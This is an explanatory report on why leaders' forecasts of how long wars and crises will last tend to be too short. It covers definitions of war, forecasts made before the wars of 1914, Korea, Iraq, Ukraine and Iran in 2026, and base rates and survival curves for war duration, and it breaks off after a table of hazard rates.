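# Why predictions of how long wars and crises last are too short

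## What counts as a war, a crisis and a forecast that is too short

Leaders who start wars and officials who manage crises often predict how long the war or crisis will last, and many of their predictions are much too short. Political scientists have measured how long wars last and asked why they are hard to stop, and psychologists have studied why people underestimate the time their own plans will take. The question of why predictions are too short also comes up for epidemics, infrastructure failures and disputes between governments and AI companies.

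A duration forecast is a prediction, made before or during an event, of when the event will end. Calling a forecast too short requires knowing how long the event lasted, and the recorded length of a war depends a good deal on who measures it.

### Two definitions of war

Research on the length of wars relies heavily on two datasets. The older one, Correlates of War, grew out of work by the political scientist J. David Singer and the historian Melvin Small, and covers wars since 1816. *The COW Typology of War* (Sarkees) defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. The 1,000 includes soldiers who die later of their wounds or of disease caught in the war zone, but not civilians. Both sides must be able to fight back, so a massacre is not a war however many people it kills. In wars between states, a state counts as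 a participant only if it commits 1,000 troops or loses 100 in battle (Sarkees 2023, *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*).

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, uses a much lower threshold. It records an armed conflict in any calendar year in which fighting over territory or government, with a state on at least one side, kills at least 25 people. It calls the conflict a war in years when the fighting kills at least 1,000. UCDP also counts civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment. The lower threshold brings in many more cases. UCDP's data for 2024 list 61 conflicts involving a state, of which only eleven were wars.

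Counting deaths by calendar year can exclude a conflict because of when the deaths occur. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) gives the example of a conflict that kills 30 people between June and September, which makes that year a year of conflict. If the 30 deaths instead fall between November and February, and neither calendar year reaches 25 deaths, the dataset records no conflict.

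A war's start date also depends on the definition. In Eritrea's war of independence from Ethiopia, the first deaths came in September 1961, but the toll did not reach 25 in a single year until three years later. The Uppsala data record both dates. Staniland (2017), in *When did which insurgency start?*, discusses a revolt by the JVP, a Marxist party in Sri Lanka, that could be dated from 1987, when it began selective attacks on members of the ruling party, or from 1989, when it began all-out war on the security forces. The type of war can also change the length. Correlates of War lists a civil war in Vietnam from 1960 and a war between states from 1965, when the United States began bombing the North, so the Vietnam War lasted either fifteen years or ten. Sambanis, in *What Is Civil War*, traced the differences between lists of civil wars mainly to disagreements about how much violence makes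 a war, when it starts and ends, and whether it is a civil war.

### Crises, emergencies and standoffs

"Crisis" is a looser word than "war". A West Point Press paper on NATO's strategy uses it for floods, mass starvation, cyberattacks on a central bank and an arms race between rivals, and notes that each would need very different tools.

Scholars of international relations use the word "crisis" more narrowly. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, define a state as being in crisis when its top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. An international crisis begins on the day the first state perceives all three. It ends on the day the last state perceives that the threat, the time pressure and the danger of fighting are falling back towards normal. A crisis can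 occur without any fighting. The project's current list, *Version 16*, has 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. Because the definition depends on what officials believed, the coders look for the opening day in diaries, memoirs and speeches, and a crisis can outlast the event that set it off.

This report also uses the terms "emergency" and "standoff" to sort events by how they end. An emergency is an urgent harmful event, such as a burst dam, an epidemic or a power cut, that ends mainly by repair or containment, without an opponent's consent. A standoff is a dispute, such as a siege, a strike or a blockade, in which each party waits for the other to yield, and which ends by agreement, ruling or surrender. Engineers can try to estimate how much repair work is left in an emergency, but a party to a standoff has to guess how long its opponent will hold out. An event can be both. When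 criminals lock a hospital's computers, the hospital faces an emergency while its staff restore the backups, and a standoff for as long as it refuses to pay the ransom. An international crisis in Brecher and Wilkenfeld's sense is usually a standoff backed by the threat of military force.

### When a war is over

A war can appear to end with a ceasefire, a declaration of victory, a peace treaty, or a gradual decline in fighting with no clear last battle.

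Ceasefires are common and often fail. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* lists 2,202 of them in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, about twenty per conflict, though some were verbal or one-sided. Correlates of War therefore treats a ceasefire as the end of a war only if the fighting does not resume. If an agreed truce lasts more than thirty days but breaks down within a year, the coders count one war and subtract the truce from its length. Sarkees gives two examples. In the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, a three-week truce was too short to subtract, so the war's recorded length is 35.9 months. The Second Schleswig-Holstein War of 1864 lasted about six months, but its recorded length is 3.6 months because a formal truce took up about two of them. Judgements about particular truces still differ. *Durations of wars* (2026), a statistical blog post on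 freerangestats.info, counted the 2026 Iran war as ongoing despite a ceasefire because a blockade remained in force.

Neither dataset treats one side's declaration of victory as an ending. Correlates of War counts a side's apparent defeat as the end of a war only if combat then stops for at least a year. It ignores the date of a peace treaty unless that date coincides with the end of combat. Many wars never have a treaty. *How wars end* (Sweijs and Bertolini, 2022) reports that of 63 wars between states from 1946 to 2005, 16% ended in a peace agreement, 30% in a ceasefire and 21% in victory for one side. The remaining third had none of these endings. Of the peace agreements made between 1975 and 2018, 37% broke down, three quarters of those within two years.

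When a war fades out, Correlates of War dates its end to the last major engagement before deaths fell below its threshold, while Uppsala uses 31 December of the last year with at least 25 deaths. Kreutz (2021) notes in *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* that the data end the Algerian government's conflict with the rebel group GIA in 2003, although the group carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005.

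An invented example shows how much a war's length can depend on which event counts as its end. Northland invades Southland on 1 March 2001. On 15 April its president declares victory, although Southland's army is still fighting. A ceasefire on 1 July holds for forty days. Heavy fighting then resumes and ends with a last big battle on 30 November. Border clashes kill 60 people in 2002, 40 in 2003 and ten in 2004, and the two governments sign a peace treaty on 1 June 2005.

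| Rule for the end of the war | End date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Northland declares victory | 15 April 2001 | 45 days |
| First ceasefire | 1 July 2001 | 122 days |
| Correlates of War: last major battle, minus the forty-day truce | 30 November 2001 | 234 days |
| Uppsala: end of the last year with 25 deaths | 31 December 2003 | 1,035 days |
| Peace treaty | 1 June 2005 | 1,553 days |

If Northland's president had promised that the war would last six months, the forecast would be right under the first two rules and wrong under the other three. Anyone testing a forecast has to choose the rule beforehand. Otherwise the president or a critic can pick whichever ending gives the result they want.

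### Median, mean and skew

Suppose that five wars last 20, 50, 100, 250 and 1,580 days. The median is the middle length, 100 days, with as many wars longer as shorter. The mean is the total of 2,000 days divided by five, or 400 days. Four of the five wars were shorter than the mean because the one very long war raises it. A distribution like this, with most cases short and a few very long, is called right-skewed.

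The lengths of real wars are distributed in the same way. Among the wars between states in Correlates of War that began between 1823 and 2003, the median length was 139 days and the mean was 408, according to freerangestats.info. Both numbers are probably a little low, because the calculation uses only the first start and end date in each record and leaves out fighting that resumed after a long truce.

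Wars last much longer in the Uppsala data. *How Does It End?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that 26% of wars between states since 1946 ended in less than thirty days and another 25% in less than a year, while those that lasted longer than a year averaged over a decade. Since that last group is about half of all the wars, the overall mean must be about five years or more, compared with 408 days in the other dataset. Some of that gap must come from the different periods covered. But CSIS notes that the long wars consist partly of sporadic clashes, and such a conflict can count as ongoing under a threshold of 25 deaths a year when it would have counted as over under a threshold of 1,000.

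### What makes a forecast too short

Politicians mostly forecast a single date, such as saying that the war will be over by Christmas. The forecast is too short if the war is still going on when the date passes. How serious the error is depends on what the speaker meant. If the speaker was nearly sure the war would end by then, one overrun counts heavily against the forecast. If the speaker meant the date as a median, the war had an even chance of outlasting it, so one overrun counts for little.

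A range, such as "between two and six months", is too short if the war outlasts its upper end. Careful forecasters attach a probability to the range. Someone who gives an 80% range, with a 10% chance on either side, should expect one war in ten to outlast it.

The third form is a probability for a date: a 70% chance that the war ends by June. No single war can show that this was too short, because the forecaster left a 30% chance of a longer one. It takes a batch. If forecasters say 70% a hundred times and only 40 of the wars end by the stated date, they were too hopeful. (A forecaster who does this for every date has in effect drawn a survival curve, the share of cases still going on after each length of time.)

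A single forecast that is too short is an error, while a bias is a tendency to err in the same direction over many cases. A collection of famous failures cannot establish a bias, because a writer who starts from long wars and looks for people who expected short ones will find some. Such a collection leaves out the short wars that people correctly predicted would be short or wrongly predicted would be long.

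When durations are skewed, "too short on average" and "too short more often than not" are separate findings. A forecast of 100 days for each of the five invented wars would be too long twice, exactly right once and too short twice, so it would appear unbiased. Yet the wars would outlast it by 300 days on average, almost entirely because of the one long war. A forecast of 400 days for each war would have an average error of zero but would be too long in four cases out of five. A sensible forecaster facing a skewed distribution can therefore make forecasts that are too short on average without any flaw of judgement.

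It also matters whom the forecast was for. A president may tell the public that a war will take weeks and tell the cabinet that it will take a year. This is strategic understatement, which means publicly naming a shorter time than one privately expects in order to win support or deter an opponent. The public number is too short, but it is not what the president expected. Speeches are easy to collect, while private estimates appear later in minutes and memoirs, if at all, so researchers cannot tell mistaken predictions from strategic understatement using speeches alone.

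### The candidate explanations

There are several explanations, and more than one can be true of the same war. The simplest is that war lengths are skewed, so a forecaster who names a typical length will be far too low for the few very long wars, which are also the ones people remember. The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants to be true, for instance that a war one already favours will be quick. Political leaders promise short wars because these are easier to win support for, whatever the leaders privately expect. A selection effect arises if the governments that attack are the ones that expect a quick win, so that optimists start a disproportionate share of wars. A war can also last longer than every forecast because of a commitment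 problem, in which no deal holds because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

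## What leaders predicted and how long the wars lasted

Writers on the belief in short wars keep citing the same few examples: the First World War, Korea, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the American invasion of Iraq and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is now another example. The table gives the forecasts and their audiences. Each war's length is counted from the start of the fighting, except Korea's, which is counted from the day of the forecast, almost four months into the war.

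| War | Who forecast, when and to whom | Forecast | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | Kaiser Wilhelm II, to departing troops, August 1914 (public) | Home before the leaves fall | 4 years 3 months |
| First World War | Lord Kitchener, to the British cabinet, August 1914 (private) | At least three years | 4 years 3 months |
| Korea | General MacArthur, to President Truman, 15 October 1950 (private) | Organised resistance over by Thanksgiving, 39 days later | 2 years 9 months |
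| Afghanistan | Leonid Brezhnev, to his ambassador in Washington, early 1980 (private) | Three to four weeks | Just over 9 years |
| Iraq | Donald Rumsfeld, to a radio audience, 14 November 2002 (public) | Five months at most | 6 weeks to the end of "major combat"; 8 years 9 months to the American withdrawal |
| Ukraine | Russian invasion plan, early 2022 (secret) | Ten days | More than three years |
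| Iran | Donald Trump, to *The New York Times*, 1 March 2026 (public) | Four to five weeks | 281 days by 6 December 2026, and continuing |

The evidence for these rows is uneven. Officials took notes when MacArthur spoke to Truman, but Brezhnev's remark comes from the memoirs that his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, published fifteen years later.

### "Over by Christmas" in 1914

Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) popularized the Kaiser's promise to his soldiers, which fits the familiar story that Europeans went to war in 1914 expecting to be home in months. Some people did have reasons to expect a short war. Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the German General Staff, wrote in 1909 that long wars had become impossible because nations depended on uninterrupted trade and industry. The German army planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia.

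But planning for a quick victory did not mean that German leaders expected one. Helmuth von Moltke, who succeeded Schlieffen and commanded the army in 1914, had warned the Kaiser years earlier that a war with France would be long and wearisome. His uncle, the elder Moltke, told the German parliament in 1890 that the next European war might last seven years, or thirty. The historian Stig Förster has argued that the General Staff never really believed a war would be short. On this reading, the generals gambled on a quick victory because they doubted that Germany could win a long war.

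In Britain the best-known pessimist was Lord Kitchener, who became war secretary on 5 August 1914. He told a surprised cabinet that the war would last at least three years and that Britain would need an army of millions. His view was hardly a secret, since his first appeal for volunteers asked men to serve for three years or until the war ended. (Even Kitchener's three years fell fifteen months short of the real length, though he had given it as a minimum.)

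The phrase "over by Christmas" is mostly a claim about the British public. Stuart Hallifax, in a 2010 article in *First World War Studies*, found that the belief was much less widespread in 1914 than later accounts suggest. The evidence is easy to misread, because a recruit who wrote that he hoped to be back by Christmas was not necessarily predicting it. People looking back after four years of war also had good reason to remember themselves as naive in the autumn of 1914.

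The First World War is a weaker example of this error than its fame suggests. In 1914, some leaders expected the war to last months, while others with much the same information expected it to last years. Quoting only the Kaiser gives the false impression that they all expected a short war.

### Korea, Afghanistan, Iraq and Ukraine

In October 1950 Truman flew to Wake Island to meet Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea. The North Korean army was collapsing. MacArthur said that formal resistance would end by Thanksgiving, that he hoped to have the Eighth Army back in Japan by Christmas, and that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention. China sent troops across the border within days. On 25 November, two days after Thanksgiving, they began an offensive that drove the UN forces out of North Korea. The armistice was not signed until July 1953.

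MacArthur made this forecast in a closed meeting, so a wish to win over the public cannot explain it, although a general may want to sound confident in front of his president. His estimate for the North Korean army alone may have been sound. His mistake was to treat Chinese intervention as too unlikely to matter. In November, newspapers reported that he expected to have troops home by Christmas, and his last offensive became known by that phrase. He complained in his memoirs that the press had twisted a remark about a troop withdrawal he hoped for into a prediction of success.

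The Soviet leadership also seems to have believed its own forecast. According to Dobrynin, Brezhnev assured him soon after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 that the operation would be over in three or four weeks. By February 1980 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, was telling colleagues in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that Afghanistan would need a year or a year and a half to become stable. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, so even Ustinov's longer forecast covered at most about a sixth of the war.

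Iraq is harder to judge. Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, said in a radio interview in November 2002 that the use of force might last five days, five weeks or five months, "but it certainly isn't going to last any longer than that". In February 2003 he told troops at Aviano air base in Italy that it might last six days or six weeks, but he doubted it would last six months. Dick Cheney, the vice-president, said on television just before the invasion that the war would take weeks rather than months.

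American troops took Baghdad three weeks after they crossed the border. On 1 May 2003, six weeks into the war, President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat. The Correlates of War dataset also ends the war between the two states in early May, and counts the fight against the insurgents as a separate war. Rumsfeld was right by that rule, but wrong by more than eight years for the American soldiers who stayed until December 2011. In that sentence he had forecast how long the Iraqi army could resist, which he understood fairly well, and not how long it would take to leave behind a government that could survive.

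Vladimir Putin gave no public end date for the war when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In November 2022, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, drew on material from Ukraine's general staff to report that the Russian plan allowed ten days to overrun the country, with annexation to follow by August. An article celebrating victory, which the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published on the third day of the invasion and then removed, also suggests that Russia expected a quick win.

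Some of Ukraine's supporters also expected a quick end. General Mark Milley, America's most senior officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale attack. Milley did not want Kyiv to fall, so wishful thinking cannot explain his estimate. He and the Russian planners both seem to have underestimated how well Ukraine would fight.

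### The war on Iran since February 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. *How long will the Iran war last?* (Sherman, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compiles statements about the war's length by President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Trump gave no end date on 28 February. On 1 March he told *The New York Times* that "we intended four to five weeks". The next day he repeated the estimate but added that the United States could go on far longer, and Hegseth said the war might last two, four or six weeks. On 10 March Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the initial timeline was about four to six weeks.

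During March the forecasts became vaguer and, if anything, shorter. On 9 March Trump said the war would end "very soon". On 11 March he told the news site Axios that it would end any time he wanted it to, and on 13 March he said he would know it was over when he felt it in his bones, which is too vague to score as a forecast. On 26 March, nearly four weeks into the war, he told his cabinet that the mission was far ahead of its schedule of four to six weeks. On 31 March he said the job could take another two weeks, maybe three.

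The first forecast implied that the war would end between 28 March and 4 April, and the forecast of 31 March implied an end between 14 and 21 April. The expected end had slipped by seventeen days in a month, while Trump was saying that the war was ahead of schedule.

The bombing did stop within six weeks, when Iran and the United States agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, 39 days after the first strikes. If the ceasefire had held, historians would probably count this as a short war that a leader predicted correctly. But talks in Pakistan failed on 11 April, and Trump announced a naval blockade the next day. On 16 April he said that the war should be ending pretty soon. By 20 April he was noting that both world wars and Vietnam had lasted for years, though he still expected a deal "relatively quickly". He then extended the ceasefire indefinitely, according to ABC News' *Is an Iran deal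 ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026).

Talks and strikes alternated over the next three months. American aircraft bombed southern Iran on 7 May, after Iranian forces had targeted American warships. Later that month, Trump said that peace talks were in their final stages. On 7 June Iran fired at Israel for the first time since the ceasefire. Within days, AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026) reported a second round of American airstrikes, and Iran responded with attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. On 10 June, when the war was more than three months old, CBS News' *When will the Iran war end?* (2026) noted that Trump was still offering timelines ranging from a few days to a few weeks.

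News of a peace agreement came four days later. Hussain (2026) wrote in the *South China Morning Post* article *No victory, no defeat* that the war had ended, for now, after 108 days, and that many analysts expected the agreement to collapse. According to *Timeline* (2026), a chronology by China's state news agency Xinhua, the two governments signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them sixty days to reach a final settlement. American forces struck Iran again on 26 June. On 8 July they hit 80 targets, Iran attacked 85 American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, and Trump declared the ceasefire over. He agreed to further talks that week, but CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026) quoted him insisting that the ceasefire was still over.

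The sixty days ran out on 17 August without a settlement, and Washington turned to sanctions. Six months into the war, ABC News' *Trump used to say he saw a quick end* (2026) reported that the president was now "not in a hurry" to resume talks. By then the war had cost the United States more than $37.5 billion. That week Trump shared an image with the words "MISSION ACCOMPLISHED 2026", a reference to the banner that hung behind Bush when he announced the end of major combat in Iraq.

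In the autumn, with congressional elections approaching, Trump changed his account of the original forecast. He wrote on 1 October that his estimate of four to six weeks had been for removing Iran's nuclear threat, and that he had done it in one night. He told *Time* that he had met his timeline and then chosen to go further, and that the press had fed the public the figure of four to six weeks. PolitiFact rated the nuclear claim false. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), PolitiFact counted at least five occasions on which Trump had predicted that the war would last weeks, and the White House could not supply one on which he had limited the estimate to the nuclear threat. CNN's fact-checker, Daniel Dale, agreed that the claim was false. *Trump busted for trying to scramble his timeline for the Iran war* (2026), Raw Story's summary of his findings, noted that Leavitt's list of goals on 10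 March had included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and weakening its allied militias.

A better defence of Trump's forecast would be that it covered only the main bombing campaign, which lasted 39 days and so fell within the four to six weeks he predicted. He told his cabinet in March that this was the time needed "to achieve our mission", and Leavitt said on 8 April that Trump had meant a military operation to dismantle the threat from Iran. Trump made a similar argument in April, when he said that from a military standpoint the war had taken much less than six weeks. Rumsfeld had also distinguished between the time needed to break an army and the time needed to end a war, but Trump had not made that distinction when he gave the forecast.

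Diplomacy picked up around the elections. On 2 November Iranian sources told Reuters that they thought a new American attack was more likely than a deal (*Iran says contacts over ending war continue*, 2026). After his party's heavy losses, Trump called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). By 1 December he was saying that the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials said they had specific plans to force an end to the blockade (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026).

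On 6 December the talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in March. American ships were blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that a projectile hit an anchored tanker off the United Arab Emirates that day, and that an incident off Oman hours later was the sixth involving tankers in the region in three days. The American military also said that one of its own aircraft had probably brought down the F-16 it had lost over the strait two days earlier.

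The war was then 281 days old, nearly seven times the six weeks at the top of the administration's range. Six weeks was a bold forecast, since it was less than a third of the median length of past wars between states. But the size of the error depends on the rule for dating the war's end. If the coders of Correlates of War counted April to July as a truce, despite the strikes in May and June, they would subtract 91 days and get a length of 190 days. If they decided that the fighting since April had killed too few soldiers to count as war, they could date the end to the first ceasefire, and the forecast would be correct.

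### Wars that ended on time or early

The 1991 Gulf War is the usual counterexample. The American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January and stopped fighting on 28 February, after a ground campaign of about a hundred hours. Saddam Hussein had promised a long and bloody struggle, and many Americans feared another Vietnam. But on 8 February, before the ground attack, the political scientist John Mearsheimer published an article in *The New York Times* headlined "Liberation in Less Than a Week". Lists of failed predictions leave out forecasts like his, which was public, specific and correct.

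In 1967 the CIA told President Lyndon Johnson that Israel would quickly defeat its Arab neighbours if war came, and Israel did so in six days. Other forecasts have been too long. Napoleon III of France expected the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria to last long enough for him to step in as mediator, but the Prussians won the decisive battle less than three weeks after the war began. Whether a forecast was too long or too short can also depend on whether it is compared with one campaign or the whole war. The British government planned for the Second World War to last at least three years. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, far sooner than the Allies expected, but the war as a whole lasted almost six years, longer than the British had planned for.

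A more recent forecast, about Afghanistan, was too long. In June 2021 American intelligence agencies reportedly thought that the Afghan government might survive for about six months after the last American troops left. By early August they had cut the estimate to between one and three months. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete. Six months later Milley estimated that Kyiv might hold out for only three days. American officials had overestimated how long one government would last and then underestimated another, which looks more like difficulty in judging untested armies than a fixed tendency to expect quick endings.

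Short wars can also last longer than leaders predict. When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 over its treatment of Kosovo, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said on television that she did not see it as a long-term operation. The bombing lasted 78 days. Few people remember her remark as a great error, because the war was still short and NATO got most of what it wanted.

### The objection from hand-picked cases

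Most of the forecasts in the table are famous failures, which cannot by themselves show that leaders' forecasts are biased. Suppose leaders forecast the median length of 139 days for each of a hundred wars. If those wars follow the usual pattern, about fifty will last longer and fifty will end sooner. If a historian then writes a book about the ten longest, all ten forecasts in it will be far too short, even though the leaders had no tendency to guess low.

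After choosing which wars to include, a writer can also choose which predictions to quote from each. For 1914, a writer can quote the Kaiser, who expected a short war, or Kitchener, who expected a long one. For Iran, a writer can quote Trump's estimate of four to five weeks and leave out the next day's remark that the United States could go on far longer.

Two military historians have written at length about the belief in short wars. *Over by Christmas*, a 2005 paper by the British major general Jonathan Bailey for the Association of the United States Army, describes how expecting a quick campaign leads governments to send too few troops. The occupation of Iraq was then in its third year. Cathal Nolan's *The Allure of Battle* (2017) covers several centuries of war up to 1945. Nolan argues that commanders kept hoping for a single decisive battle that would end the war, but wars between major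 powers usually ended when one side was exhausted.

Both writers make a good case that the belief in quick victory is old and has done great damage, but neither set out to measure how often it was correct. Nolan relies heavily on wars between major powers, where a quick victory was always unlikely because a large state can lose a battle and raise another army. Generals who expected to beat a much weaker neighbour in a month may often have been right, but their wars would have little place in either book.

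A fair test would use every war on a list compiled for another purpose, such as the Correlates of War list. For each war, researchers would collect the forecasts that leaders and commanders made before the fighting or in its first weeks, including forecasts of a long war. They would need cabinet minutes, war plans and diaries as well as speeches, and would record whether each forecast was public or private and exactly what it covered. They would also set one rule for when a war ends before looking at any lengths. Ideally, the people extracting the forecasts would not know how long the war had lasted, though few historians could meet that condition for a war as well known as the First World War.

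The record of forecasts is incomplete. Putin named no date in public, and Trump named none on the first day. If leaders who expect a long war tend to keep quiet about it, perhaps for the same political reasons that lead others to promise a short one, the recorded forecasts will be shorter on average than what leaders believed. The record also omits any wars that governments decided against because they expected years of fighting.

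No published study seems to have scored forecasts of war length, recorded in advance, against results across a wide sample of wars. The nearest is probably Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973). Blainey looked across the international wars since 1700, including short ones, and concluded that governments commonly went to war expecting to win quickly. His sample was much wider than a list of disasters, but he relied on his reading of the history and did not score forecasts against results. Volunteer forecasters on prediction websites do record dated probabilities in advance, as they did for Ukraine, but even a large set of questions about Ukraine covers only one war.

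## How long wars last: the median, the mean and the extreme cases

Nobody has scored leaders' forecasts across a wide sample of wars, so the best check on any single forecast is how long past wars lasted. Forecasters call this a base rate, meaning how often something happened, or how long it lasted, in comparable past cases. A base rate also shows how far off a sensible forecaster would often be, and so how much error is left for psychology and politics to explain.

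### Base rates for wars and crises

The earlier figures for wars between states, a median of 139 days and a mean of 408, come from 95 wars that Peter Ellis analysed on his statistics blog, freerangestats.info. The shortest is the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador, which lasted four days. The longest is the American phase of the Vietnam War, which lasted 3,734 days, just over ten years, and accounts for almost a tenth of all the days of war on the list. Without it, the mean would drop to about 373 days, while the median would hardly change.

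Ellis also found no trend in how long wars lasted over the nearly two centuries that the list covers, which makes the older wars a better guide than one might expect. But the list stops in 2003, so it misses a recent burst of fighting. Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, more than in any other year in its records, which start in 1946. They include Russia's war in Ukraine, then in its fourth year, and a four-day clash between India and Pakistan.

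Other ways of counting give very different figures for wars between states. *Civil war termination* (2013) gives a median of less than three months for interstate wars that began and ended after 1945. The median is just under a year in the Uppsala data that CSIS analysed. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives a mean of 2.1 years for the 38 wars that Correlates of War lists since 1946. That is almost double Ellis's mean from the same dataset, probably because the paper counts calendar years, so a war that runs from December to January counts as two years.

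Civil wars last much longer than wars between states. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, studied 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Their median length was 5.5 years and their mean 8.8, but 25 of them, including the six longest, were still going on when the data ended. Leaving out these wars or treating them as finished would have made the estimates too low. Fearon instead fitted a curve that treats each unfinished war's length so far as a minimum, which raised the median to 7.1 years and the mean to 11.1.

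Those averages cover very different wars. Wars that grew out of coups or popular revolutions had a median of 2.1 years, because the fight for the capital is usually decided quickly. What Fearon calls "sons of the soil" wars had a median of 23.2 years. In these, an ethnic minority in an outlying region fights settlers from the majority and the state that backs them, or fights over the region's oil and minerals.

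The death threshold matters even more for civil wars than for wars between states. Fearon's list requires 1,000 deaths in total and an average of 100 a year. Correlates of War has a stricter threshold, and its 191 civil wars since 1946 lasted only 3.5 years on average, according to Clauset and colleagues. Some long wars kill few people. By 2008 the Ethiopian government had been fighting the Oromo Liberation Front for 25 years, and an estimated 650 people had died. The Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in the four years after 1945.

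International crises are shorter than wars. Chiba and Johnson (2019), in *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration*, measured the length of 255 crises between 1946 and 2001 from the International Crisis Behavior data. The crises lasted between 2 and 1,462 days, with a median of 70 and a mean of about 146. Some involved war, including Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. Chiba and Johnson estimate that a military coalition on one side lengthens a crisis by about 284 days, because allies have to agree among themselves and their opponent has to work out what several governments will accept. That increase is almost twice the mean length of a crisis, and the estimate relies on a statistical model to separate the effect of coalitions from their tendency to form in crises that are hard to resolve, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

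| Events | Cases | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| International crises, 1946–2001 | 255 | 70 days | 146 days |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 95 | 139 days | 408 days |
| Civil wars, 1945–1999 | 128 | 7.1 years | 11.1 years |
| Civil wars from coups and revolutions | 22 | 2.1 years | 3 years |
| "Sons of the soil" civil wars | 21 | 23.2 years | 33.7 years |

The mean is well above the median in every row, so all five distributions are right-skewed.

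### A forecaster with no bias

Forecasts of the median can be too short on average without being too short more than half the time, as in the five invented wars. For the 95 real wars, a forecast of 139 days each time would have fallen short by an average of 269 days, the difference between the mean of 408 days and the median of 139.

The average is so lopsided because a forecast can be too short by much more than it can be too long. The shortest war lasted four days, so a forecast of 139 days was never more than 135 days too long, but it was almost ten years too short for Vietnam. All of the excess comes from the longer half of the wars, so these must have outlasted the forecast by at least twice 269 days on average, or about a year and a half.

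The median gives the smallest error when forecasting a typical war. The mean is better for a finance ministry that has to pay for many wars, because a ministry that sets aside money for only the median of 139 days each time will eventually run out.

Skew is therefore an excuse for a leader who forecasts the median, but most of the famous forecasts were shorter. By Ellis's count, only a third of wars between states had ended by day 74, so fewer than a third were as short as the four to five weeks Trump predicted for Iran. Rumsfeld's limit of five months for Iraq was close to the median, so if Iraq had been a typical war, his claim that it "certainly" would not last longer would have had almost an even chance of being wrong.

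Leaders can reply that their war is not typical, and sometimes they are right. A strong state that attacks a weak one has some reason to expect a short war, and political scientists such as Scott Bennett and Allan Stam have built statistical models to estimate how much difference that makes. But leaders who make this argument have to explain why their war belongs with the shorter ones.

### Forecasting a war that is already under way

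A forecast made on the first day of a war goes out of date as the war continues, because it has already outlasted the shortest wars. Statisticians account for this with a survival curve, S(t), which gives the share of wars that last longer than t days. S(0) is 1, and S(139) is one half because the median war lasts 139 days.

Now take a war that has already lasted s days. The chance that it will last longer than m days in total is S(m) divided by S(s): the wars that outlast day m, as a share of those that outlast day s. The conditional median is the value of m that makes this chance one half, so that

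S(m) = S(s) / 2.

Ellis made this calculation for the Iran war on 13 May 2026, when it had lasted 74 days. He ranked the past wars by length and drew a smooth curve through the shares that had lasted beyond each length. On that curve, about 33% had ended by day 74, so S(74) was 0.67. The curve falls to half of that, 0.335, at day 261, so the conditional median was 261 days. In the same way, he estimated a 10% chance that the war would end by day 95, then three weeks away, and a 10% chance that it would last beyond day 1,752, which gives an 80% interval of 95 to 1,752 days.

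A war between states had an even chance of ending within 139 days of its start, but one still being fought after 74 days had an even chance of ending within another 187 days.

On 6 December 2026 the war, counted without a break, reached day 281, past the median of 261 days. This is consistent with Ellis's estimate, because half of all wars in the same position would outlast the median. But the outlook from day 281 is worse. Of the past wars still going on at day 261, about two in five lasted beyond day 1,141, or just over three years, and one in five beyond day 1,752.

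Placing the Iran war on this curve at day 281 mixes two definitions of war, because Ellis counts the blockade as war and Correlates of War counts only sustained combat. If April to July counts as a truce, the war would be 190 days long, still shorter than the conditional median. The method also considers only the time elapsed, not who is fighting, what they are fighting over, or whether the two sides are talking.

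### Why the chance of an ending falls

The hazard rate is the chance that an ongoing case ends in the next day, month or year. If S(t) is the share of wars that last more than t days, a war that has lasted t days has a 1 − S(t + 30) / S(t) chance of ending within the next thirty. Ellis's figures allow a rough estimate of the monthly rate at different stages of a war between states.

| Stage of the war | Still going on at the start | Still going on at the end | Chance of ending, per month |
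|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to day 74 | 100% | 67% | 15% |
| Day 74 to day 139 | 67% | 50% | 13% |
| Day 139 to day 261 | 50% | 34% | 9% |
| Day 261 to day 1,141 | 34% | 13% | 3% |

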